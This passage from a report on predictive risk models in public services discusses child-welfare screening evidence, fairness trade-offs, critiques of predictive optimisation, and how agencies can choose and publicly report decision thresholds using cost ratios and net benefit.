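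The results after launch were not bad overall. The share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63% to 56%. Screeners investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about White children than before.

However, the fault involved only one kind of error. Screeners could look up the correct records and had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after a tool arrives will be as good at spotting wrong scores. Looking up the records also might not reveal a problem if the tool had correctly calculated a score from a poor target.

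Screeners seem to have corrected some of those scores too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues in which screeners' overrides reduced the racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced. According to the ACLU, some screeners disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's socioeconomic status. They had to guess, because the tool does not show them the values behind a score. Saxena and Guha also cite research that found screeners received very little information about how the tool worked and made a collaborative game of learning more.

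Caseworkers in Douglas County, who used a similar tool built by largely the same developers, also relied on their own judgement. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), by Wildeman and three co-authors, analysed verbatim transcripts of their discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors, and that it did not account for context. They seldom changed a decision to match a score, though they did not object in principle to using the tool.

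Other officials rely on software too much, as inspectors found with some British police investigators who use face searches. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research which found that people are more likely to over-rely on software when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and less likely to when they have to answer for their decisions. Whether people follow a mistaken recommendation can also depend on the direction of the mistake. When human error made sentencing recommendations too harsh, judges in Maryland tended to discount them, but they were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

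Part of the difference between child welfare and policing may be that the reviewers have different information. An Allegheny screener has the call and the family's records, and can form a view without the score. A police officer checking a possible match looks at the same two pictures the software compared, so a lookalike that the software wrongly matches may well fool the officer too.

Even the most careful reviewer cannot catch some errors. In Allegheny, every call goes to a screener, whatever its score, but the benefits agency's staff see only the 400 claims that the model flags, so nobody looks at the 280 faulty claims it misses. An employee who checks one claim at a time also cannot notice that the model wrongly flags minority claimants at six times the rate of others. To find that out, the agency has to count errors by group across many claims, including a sample of those the model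 did not flag.

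## When does prediction serve the public, and when is it the wrong tool?

The best evidence that a predictive model can help the people an agency serves comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report an experiment in which social workers in one Colorado county were given a model's scores for some families but not others. They used hospital records to see how the children fared.

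### A randomised trial in Colorado

In this county, a team of about five social workers discusses each report of possible abuse or neglect and decides whether to investigate. Teams investigate about 30% of reports. The scoring tool comes from the developers of the Allegheny tool and likewise scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal to foster care. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. The tool does not use race or the caller's current report, so the team always has important information that the score lacks.

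Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups. Teams could see scores for only one group, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams didn't have to use the scores, but they mentioned a score in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where scores were available.

Grimon and Mills counted the types of hospital visits that are linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

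| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Substance-related visits per 100 children | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| High-priority visits per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Combined index of harm | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

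The evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers chose the index's six kinds of visit before the trial, and all six fell. But only the combined index and the result for the worst 1% were statistically significant (p < 0.05), and the researchers had not specified in advance how to combine the six or that they would look at the worst 1%. The trial was also too small to show whether the tool changed the number of children removed from home.

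Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the tool, but chance could explain the reduction. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error and withdrew. They also found that, among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

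Teams with the tool made better choices about which families to investigate, though they did not investigate more families or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% without the tool. The notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation.

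The trial therefore supports giving a score to trained staff who can disregard it, rather than letting a threshold decide. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, children would have done no better than they did when teams had the tool. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than teams without the tool did.

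### Closing gaps without losing precision

Defenders of predictive models also point out that making a model fairer need not make it much less accurate. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested this in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, using four programmes with limited places. Three came from their work with governments, and the fourth was an imagined programme for which they used public data.

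| Programme | Whom or what the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach | White and non-white people |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings and similar properties, for safety inspections | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out, for support | Pupils too old for their grade and others |
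| DonorsChoose, a US charity | 1,000 classroom fundraising appeals, for advice | Poorer schools and others |

The researchers measured fairness by recall, because a programme that offers help does most harm when it misses people who need it. In Kansas, the models initially had about 50% higher recall for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The researchers gave each group its own threshold to equalise recall without changing the total number of places. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on a later one. The gaps shrank substantially, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

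A hypothetical programme with 500 places shows how this can happen. Group A has 400 people in need and group B has 200. Using a model's scores, the agency gives 400 places to group A, 240 of them to people in need, and 100 places to group B, 64 of them to people in need. Recall is 60% for A and 32% for B, and precision is 60.8%. The agency then moves 80 places from the lowest-scoring people selected in A, half of whom are in need, to the next-highest-scoring people in B, 45% of whom are in need. The programme now reaches 40 fewer people in need in A and 36 more in B, so recall becomes 50% in both groups and precision falls only to 60.0%.

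The exchange lowers precision only slightly because people just above and just below a threshold are about equally likely to be in need. If the model were much worse at finding need in group B, and only 10% of the next 80 people were in need, the same exchange would raise B's recall to just 36% and lower precision to 54.4%. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in such cases, and in programmes with so many places that they must go far down the model's ranking. They tested only one definition of fairness, and only programmes that allocate help or attention, so their results do not show that an agency could equalise wrongful fraud investigations across groups with as little loss of precision.

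### Many models with the same accuracy

An agency may also be able to reduce harm by choosing a different model. Suppose ten models classify the same ten people, and each misclassifies a different person. All ten models are 90% accurate, but the choice of model determines who is misclassified. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model disadvantages a group, developers can almost always find an equally accurate one that disadvantages the group less.

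Equally accurate models can differ only so much, because two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong about it. The benefits model makes 460 mistakes at the middle threshold, so another model with the same accuracy could treat at most 920 of the 10,000 claims differently. If each model made only 50 mistakes, they could disagree on at most 100 claims. When a model is very accurate, switching to an equally accurate one leaves little room for improvement, though many models used on people are much less accurate.

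Under American rules on employment, housing and credit, a company must justify an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. It can still lose if the person suing identifies an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to look for that alternative before they use a model. Developers already try many versions to find the most accurate one, so comparing the versions' effects on each group adds little work, while an outsider rarely has the data to do it. They cite an independent review of Upstart, an online lender, that found models with less disparity and comparable performance. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports that several federal and state regulators had told firms to make such searches.

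A benefits agency could do the same, because it is hard to justify choosing the more harmful of two models that serve the policy equally well. But the agency would have to decide which harms count. Amsterdam corrected Smart Check for one kind of bias, but it showed others in its pilot. A model can also look fairest in a test by luck. When Rodolfa and colleagues picked the best-performing model for each ethnic group in Kansas, the combination did worse on later data for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of the population. An agency that searches through many models should therefore test its choice on data it did not use in the search.

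### The argument against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, think that improving these systems one at a time misses a deeper problem. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then making decisions about those individuals based on the prediction. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool qualify. A model that directs police patrols to a neighbourhood does not, because it makes no decision about an individual, and neither does one that imitates past staff decisions. Their argument has four steps:

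1. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and a system that breaks those promises is not legitimate.
2. Seven flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building such a system, so they recur from one use to the next.
3. Technical changes cannot remove the flaws without giving up what made the system attractive.
4. Agencies should therefore treat such a system as illegitimate unless its developers show how it avoids the flaws.

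A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A pupil may be very likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring will not change that. Defenders of prediction can reply that an agency can measure whether acting on predictions works. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. It also cites a study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings that found little or no effect. Wang and colleagues respond that such trials take years and cost money, so needing them removes much of the appeal of a model that an agency can build cheaply from old records.

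Developers also predict proxies for the outcomes they care about, as with medical costs and tax credits. They can choose better proxies, but some mismatch nearly always remains. The population a model is used on may also differ from its training data. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, which scores American defendants before trial, using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead to too many detentions. As in Amsterdam, recalibration would correct the probabilities but not the ranking.

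Many social outcomes are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a formula using two facts about a defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. Epic, a large health technology company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study found an AUC of 0.63. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Even a weak model can be better than guessing, but a simple formula that people can check may do just as well.

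Wang and colleagues also object that no adjustment can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. The results in Kansas and El Salvador are a partial answer, since they suggest that an agency with one clear goal can often come close to meeting it. But equalizing error rates doesn't address the causes of differences between groups, and sometimes it is better to change something other than the model. For example, courts can send defendants reminders of their hearings instead of detaining those who seem likely to miss them.

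People need a way to challenge mistakes, and none of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examined offered an adequate one. Explanations and appeals cost money, which reduces the promised savings. An agency can budget for them from the start, and if the savings then disappear, the case for the model is much weaker.

The last flaw is that people change their behaviour to get a better score. An American proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gained would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, which would have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys. People also adapt to simple published rules, so this flaw is not unique to predictive models.

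Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, though some of it comes from similar systems or from their own reasoning. This evidence shows that the flaws are common, but not how much harm they do compared with the alternatives. The Colorado trial is a limited counterexample to the idea that systems of this kind always fail. It is limited because the teams there made the decisions, and Wang and colleagues say their criticism applies less strongly the further a system is from their definition.

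The two sides also disagree about how often a decision needs only a prediction. Kleinberg and other economists argue that such decisions are common. Their example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans, some of whom die within a year and so gain little from surgery. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The model would be right about only 21% of the people whose surgery was postponed. The economists can reply that other patients would benefit from those operations. Wang and colleagues object that the model predicts death, not who would gain most from surgery, and that it does not account for how much risk each patient is willing to take.

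### Better predictions or more places

An agency that accepts prediction in principle still has to decide how much to spend on it. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* offers a way to calculate whether a better model or more places would reach more of the people in greatest need. Let α be the share of the population the programme can screen and β the share it wants to find. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, then

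recall = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation √R² both fall below the given positions. The paper's prediction-access ratio is the gain in recall from slightly more capacity, divided by the gain from an equally small rise in R². The agency should buy capacity first if the cost of a percentage point of capacity, divided by the cost of a percentage point of R², is below this ratio.

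Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 jobseekers are at risk of long-term unemployment, the agency can screen 1,500 people, and R² is 0.15. The formula then gives a ratio of about 2.4. Screening another 100 people would find about 25 more who are at risk, and raising R² by one percentage point would find about 10 more. Adding the 100 places is therefore the better purchase unless it costs over 2.4 times as much as raising R² by one point.

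Better prediction helps most when a model explains either almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. In the first case, even a little information is a great improvement on choosing at random. In the second, when capacity matches need, better predictions correct the few remaining mistakes around the threshold. Most public programmes operate between these extremes, where adding capacity usually reaches more people than improving prediction does.

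The researchers checked this with German records of 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 people. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year. The model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for this kind of prediction. The table scales the model's results to 1,000 jobseekers, 150 of whom will be unemployed for more than a year.

| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed found | Recall | Precision |
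|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 28% | 42% |
| 250 | 84 | 56% | 34% |
| 400 | about 113 | 75% | 28% |

An agency that tuned for precision would screen the fewest people and miss most of those in need. The study also tested a much simpler model, a short series of questions that fits on a sheet of paper. Its recall was only 1% to 8% lower, and the agency could make up the difference by screening more people.

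These results depend on the assumption that screening someone needlessly does no harm. That is reasonable for offering job counselling but not for investigating fraud, where extra screening capacity can mean that more people are wrongly suspected. The simulated improvements in prediction also shrink every error in the same proportion, whereas a real improvement might help some groups more than others.

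Sometimes an agency does not need to rank individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues that compares choosing individuals with helping whole units, such as schools. Choosing individuals reaches more people in need only if the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. If need is concentrated in a few schools, an agency with little money may reach more students in need by helping everyone in those schools.

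### When places run short

Agencies often adopt a priority system because they have too few places, but scarcity also affects how the system treats different groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, which gives every place to the top category until all its members have one, with a weighted system that reserves a share of places for each category.

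Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. The top category contains 300 people from A and 100 from B, and everyone within a category has an equal chance. Strict ranking gives these results:

| Places | Chance for A | Chance for B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5 points | 3 |
| 400 | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 3 |
| 1,200 | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 |

If the agency cuts the programme from 1,200 places to 100, the difference between the two groups' chances of getting help halves, but the ratio more than doubles. An official may see a small gap, while someone in group B sees that people in group A are three times as likely to get help. If nobody in B belonged to the top category, nobody in B would get a place until everyone in that category had one.

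Moon and Guha illustrate this with the population of homeless shelters in a large North American city and an imagined policy that favours families over single adults. With enough housing for 5% of people, strict ranking would give refugees a 5.5% chance of getting it and others a 4.4% chance, because more of the refugees are in families. The refugees' chance would be 26% higher than that of others, compared with 13% higher under a weighted system. The weights are arbitrary, so the exact reduction in the gap means little.

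A gap between groups' chances of getting housing is not necessarily unfair, since the group with the better chance may need it more. Moon and Guha accept that a lottery may be ethically unacceptable when some people's needs are much more urgent, but they warn against using an efficient model to justify a smaller budget. Wang and colleagues are more favourable to lotteries, provided everyone in the draw meets a minimum standard. They also defend simple categories, such as those that put health workers and older people first for COVID-19 vaccines, because the public could understand and debate them.

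### What divides the two sides

Defenders of predictive models argue that rejecting a flawed model may leave a worse system in place. The people who would otherwise decide can be inconsistent and biased, as the investigations of low-scoring Black children in Colorado suggest, and categories chosen by officials can reflect lobbying or vague ideas of who deserves help. Critics reply that developers should have to prove that a model improves on existing practice, and that an agency could instead fund more places, simplify its rules or hold a lottery.

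Even comparing a tool with existing practice can be hard. New Jersey's bail reform, which took effect in 2017, gave judges an algorithmic risk assessment to advise them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but cautions that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms to prosecution. The Colorado trial avoids this problem because the same teams worked with and without the scores during the same months.

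The two sides are closest on programmes that offer help. Rodolfa and colleagues are mainly concerned about overlooking people in such programmes, and about wrongly flagging them when a decision punishes. Wang and colleagues likewise want a stronger justification for a system that imposes a burden than for one that provides an opportunity, especially when the government imposes it and nobody can opt out.

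Some decisions can both help and harm people. A child protection investigation can save a child from injury, but it can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. In the Colorado trial, children benefited from the tool without a rise in the number of investigations. If the tool had reduced injuries by sending investigators to many more homes, its supporters would also have had to say how many needless visits are worth one avoided injury.

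## How can a threshold be chosen and its consequences reported?

An agency can decide how many needless visits or suspensions it will accept for each case it finds, and it can do so before anyone tunes a model. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. Name the action that follows a flag.
2. List who gains and who loses from each kind of error.
3. Agree a range of cost ratios.
4. Compare the possible thresholds over that range.
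5. Count the errors in each group.
6. Run the model on new cases without consequences for anyone.

### From an action to a range of cost ratios

The action has to be chosen before the threshold, because the harms of each kind of error depend on the action. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, doctors should prescribe the drug only to people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, the same as the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

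The benefits agency could similarly keep paying flagged claims while it checks them. A false positive would then take up some staff time instead of cutting off a household's income, and the same officials would probably accept a much lower threshold.

Naming the action can also show that a model is unsuitable before anyone builds it. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reviews 774 uses of AI and recommends comparing the performance a task needs with the performance a model can realistically reach. Speech recognition that makes some mistakes is good enough for voicemail but not for a court transcript. A benefits model whose flags are right 55% of the time may be good enough for deciding whom to phone but not whose benefits to suspend.

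The list of who loses should include people harmed indirectly. For example, a missed error mainly costs taxpayers, but it can also hurt the household if the agency later reclaims the money.

Few people can name a cost ratio directly, but people can answer a concrete question that implies one. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so the doctor considers missing a cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The benefits agency could ask officials how many of ten equally suspicious claims would have to be faulty before they would suspend all ten. An official who answers "two" has a threshold of 20% and a cost ratio of 4.

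The agency should expect people's answers to differ. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* describes discussions with clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from 5% to 40%, which correspond to cost ratios of 19 and 1.5.

It is best to fix the range of thresholds before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the one that makes the model look best. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows results for thresholds from 5% to 95% but bases its interpretation on a range set in advance, 5% to 30%.

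### Net benefit

Net benefit combines true and false positives in one number:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of cases, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t = 1 / (1 + k) is the threshold implied by the cost ratio. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes this threshold as the probability at which a decision-maker would be indifferent between acting and not acting. Since t/(1 − t) equals 1/k, ten false positives cancel out one true positive when k is 10.

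With k at 10, the loose threshold in the benefits example has a net benefit of 400/10,000 − (1,100/10,000) × 1/10, or 0.0290. Vickers and colleagues explain that net benefit is measured in true positives, so the loose threshold is worth as much as finding 290 faulty claims among the 10,000 with no false positives.

| Cost ratio (k) | t | Flag nobody | Strict | Middle | Loose | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
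| 0.2 | 83% | 0 | −0.0020 | −0.0680 | −0.5100 | −4.7000 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | −0.0700 | −0.9000 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 0.0073 | 0.0160 | 0.0033 | −0.2667 |
| 10 | 9% | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0202 | 0.0290 | −0.0450 |
| 100 | 1% | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0218 | 0.0389 | 0.0405 |

The loose threshold is best at a ratio of 10 and the strict one at a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 0.2, every use of the model does more harm than good, so the agency should flag nobody. Net benefit ranks the options in each row in the same order as total cost does, but it makes them easier to compare with doing nothing, because an option with a net benefit below zero is worse than having no model.

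Some agencies already check everybody and want a model to reduce needless checks. Vickers and colleagues recommend that these agencies convert net benefit into the number of interventions avoided. If the benefits agency checked every claim and had a cost ratio of 20, switching to the loose threshold would be worth as much as avoiding 64 needless checks per 100 claims without missing any more errors.

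### Decision curves

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against t. At each value of t, the analyst flags every case that scores at least t and calculates the net benefit. The graph also has a line for flagging everybody and a flat line at zero for flagging nobody. An official looks for the highest line within the agreed range of t.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests possible prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous form. Using the model to choose whom to biopsy has the highest net benefit over most of the graph. If t is below 2% or 3%, biopsying every man is slightly better. The graph stops at 20% because they consider it unreasonable for a doctor or patient to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

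In the benefits example, the middle threshold would have the highest line for t between 16% and 47%, matching the cost ratios of about 1.1 to 5.1 worked out earlier.

Unlike AUC, a decision curve reveals poor calibration. If a developer divided every score by 10, a man with a 40% risk of cancer would see a risk of 4% and might decline a biopsy. The curve would show the loss of net benefit. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with cost curves, which plot the loss from errors, so the lowest line is best.

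Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest net benefit even if its lead is not statistically significant, just as a commuter would take the bus route that had been faster on average. This is reasonable when choosing between two models that are equally easy to use. The argument is weaker for introducing a new system that suspends people's income, because a small lead may be due to chance and the calculation usually leaves out the effort of running the system.

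### When the range doesn't settle the choice

If people's cost ratios run from 1 to 10, each of the three thresholds in the benefits example is best for some ratio in that range. One response is to pick the threshold whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available.

The safest threshold depends on the unit used to measure regret. If regret is counted in wrongful suspensions, the largest regret is 2,120 for the strict threshold, 880 for the middle one and 760 for the loose one, so the loose one is safest. If it is counted in missed errors, the figures are 212, 88 and 760, so the middle one is safest. Officials who disagree this widely about costs therefore can't rely on a formula to make the decision.

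In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski instead use maximum regret to deal with doubts about the model. Their main analysis assumes that the costs are known but allows the model to have the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. The threshold derived from the costs produces no regret if the model is correct and the data are unlimited, but a different threshold may work better if the model is wrong.

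One test used a single characteristic with four possible values. Wrong models led to large regret when risk could vary in any way between the four values. If risk could only stay level or rise from one value to the next, a well-chosen threshold often brought maximum regret close to zero, even with a wrong model. An agency that derives a threshold from its costs should therefore test it on real cases.

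### Limited places and people who don't respond

Choosing a threshold is also harder when a programme offers help, because some people ignore the offer and others apply without one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for 100 people. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for it, which rises to 60% if the model flags them and the service contacts them. The model ranks people perfectly by their probability of needing the service, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

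Contacting the top 40 people leads to about 30 requests. If the service has 40 places, it should contact 60 people instead, which raises the expected number of people in need who get a place from 21 to 26. If it has only 10 places and assigns them at random among those who ask, it should contact 30, although this gives places to only slightly more people in need than contacting 40 does (7.1 instead of 7.0). A manager who contacted only enough people to fill the 10 places would contact nobody, because about 10 people would ask anyway, and only 5 people in need would then be expected to get a place.

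The differences can be larger in practice. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds reached up to 40% fewer patients in need than the best threshold did. A model with an AUC of 0.806 also outperformed one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 22.8% with each at its best threshold.

The method requires an agency to know how people respond to being contacted. It also counts only the people in need who get served, so under this measure a false positive does harm only by taking up a place. That assumption suits an offer of advice but would be wrong for suspending benefits.

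In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the share of positive cases missed, the false positive rate, and the gap in recall between groups. They then raise the threshold if it would flag more people than the agency can handle. They apply the same threshold to everyone because American law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex. In over 80% of the settings they tested, the capacity limit determined the threshold, so the weights made no difference.

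An agency using this method must choose the weights carefully, because they apply to rates. In the benefits example, giving equal weight to the share of errors missed and the false positive rate would imply a cost ratio of 19, as balanced accuracy does.

### A cost weight stated openly

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were not transplanted. The national system offers each kidney to patients in order of priority, and the kidney can deteriorate while many patients turn it down. Organisations can offer it out of sequence, but that bypasses patients with higher priority.

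Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models that estimate whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence and 0.5 to bypassing the sequence needlessly. The first error therefore counts twice as much as the second, so a kidney should leave the sequence if its probability of being hard to place is above one third.

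They then counted the results for kidneys outside the lowest quality category. Their most accurate model identified 3,300 of the 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys and needlessly diverted 1,870 of the 13,612 others. A threshold based on the standard quality index alone would have identified 485 fewer hard-to-place kidneys and needlessly diverted 1,111 more of the others. A reader who thinks bypassing a patient is as bad as risking a kidney can see which number to change.

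The method also sets aside cases where uncertainty in the prediction could change the decision. The simpler models were enough to decide on 93.5% of kidneys. The other 6.5% would go to a person for review, although the study used its most accurate model in place of that person. A benefits agency could similarly send claims near the threshold to experienced staff.

Pollack and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 themselves, and publishing it does not show that it is right. The target is also a proxy. Some kidneys that 100 patients turn down still find a recipient, and offering a kidney out of sequence does not guarantee a transplant.

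### Checking groups and testing without consequences

The best threshold overall may still be unacceptable for one group. In the benefits example, the minority accounts for 108 of the 180 false positives at the middle threshold. Suppose it accounts for 14 of the 20 at the strict threshold and 480 of the 1,100 at the loose one.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, minority | 0.7% | 5.7% | 25.3% |
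| False positive rate, others | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Difference | 0.7 points | 4.7 points | 17.1 points |
| Ratio | 9 | 6 | 3 |

As in the police's face searches, the ratio is worst at the strict threshold, where the fewest minority households are wrongly flagged.

The agency should then run the model on new claims while staff work as before, without seeing the scores. Staff should also check a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. In a sample of 500, about 15 claims will contain a serious error. The agency can then estimate that the model missed about 280 such errors, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 420. Recall could therefore be anywhere between 34% and 61%, and an agency that needs a narrower range has to check more claims.

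Such a test cannot show how staff will react to the scores or whether acting on them helps anyone. An agency needs a trial like the one in Colorado to find out.

### Who has the authority to set the costs?

An agency cannot act on scores without a threshold, and every threshold implies a cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues point out that if nobody knew whether a 40% risk of cancer was high or low, nobody could use the prediction to decide on a biopsy. An agency therefore has to use some ratio, even though critics can reasonably conclude that nobody is entitled to set it, since analysts have no mandate to do so and ministers may not want to put their names to a number.

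Choosing a threshold is harder for governments than in the medical examples, where the patient bears the harm of both an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer and can discuss the choice with a doctor. When a benefit is wrongly suspended, the claimant is harmed while most of the savings go to other people, and the claimant has no say in the threshold.

The official who answers to the public for the suspensions should therefore hear from claimants, then approve the range and publish it. The police chiefs who raised their face-search threshold and restored it a month later neither publicly approved a range nor published one. If no official will defend any ratio in the range, the agency has a good reason not to suspend payments based on a score.

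### Rights as limits

Another objection is that a household with a valid claim has a right to its money, and no savings elsewhere can justify taking it away. On this view, net benefit is flawed because enough true positives can outweigh any number of wrongful suspensions.

An agency can accommodate this by ruling out some options before it compares the rest. If it may not wrongly suspend more than 1% of the households with sound claims in any group, only the strict threshold qualifies, whatever the cost ratio. The agency would wrongly suspend 160 fewer households and miss 140 more errors than it would with the middle threshold. For someone with a cost ratio of 3, the limit does as much harm overall as 87 extra missed errors, which a defender of rights would accept.

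*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* criticises fixed limits of this kind. Requiring at least 90% recall can lead to very different thresholds depending on the base rate and the model. The same is true of the 1% limit, and someone still has to justify choosing 1% rather than 0.5% or 2%.

The agency can avoid this difficulty by limiting the action. It could require staff to check a claim and hear from the claimant before stopping any payment, which would protect every household without relying on an error rate. The agency would then have to reassess the cost ratio, because a false positive would do much less harm.

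### A one-page report for the benefits agency

A decision-maker needs to see the number of people in each group next to the judgement each option implies. For the invented agency, the page could look like this.

> The minister must choose the score at which the agency suspends payment on a claim until staff have checked it. The figures cover last year's 10,000 claims, all of which staff checked.

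| | No model | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments suspended | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Serious errors found | 0 | 80 | 220 | 400 |
| Minority households wrongly suspended (of 1,900) | 0 | 14 | 108 | 480 |
| Other households wrongly suspended (of 7,600) | 0 | 6 | 72 | 620 |
| Errors missed, minority (of 150) | 150 | 120 | 75 | 24 |
| Errors missed, others (of 350) | 350 | 300 | 205 | 76 |
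| Best option if one missed error is as bad as this many wrongful suspensions | under 0.25 | 0.25 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 5.1 | 5.1 to 84 |

> Officials and claimants' representatives put the last figure between 1.5 and 4, which favours the middle threshold. The agency would then wrongly suspend one in 18 minority households with sound claims, compared with one in 106 other households with sound claims. The cause of this gap is unknown. The strict threshold would reduce these rates to one in 136 and one in 1,267, but the agency would miss 140 more errors. The agency could instead keep paying claimants while it checks their claims. This would spare wrongly flagged households most of the harm at any threshold, but some overpayments would continue for longer. The counts do not reflect differences in the size of errors or the harm from suspensions. Next year's claims may differ, so staff will check a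 random sample of unflagged claims and report again in 12 months.

The page leaves out accuracy and AUC, because neither would help the minister choose between the columns.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or whether to reduce or reclaim them. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for the groups of people it is meant for.

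The Act sets no minimum accuracy for these systems and does not require a cost ratio. In the benefits example, a developer could meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting 95.6% for the strict threshold, but an official would learn very little from that figure about whom the agency would suspend.

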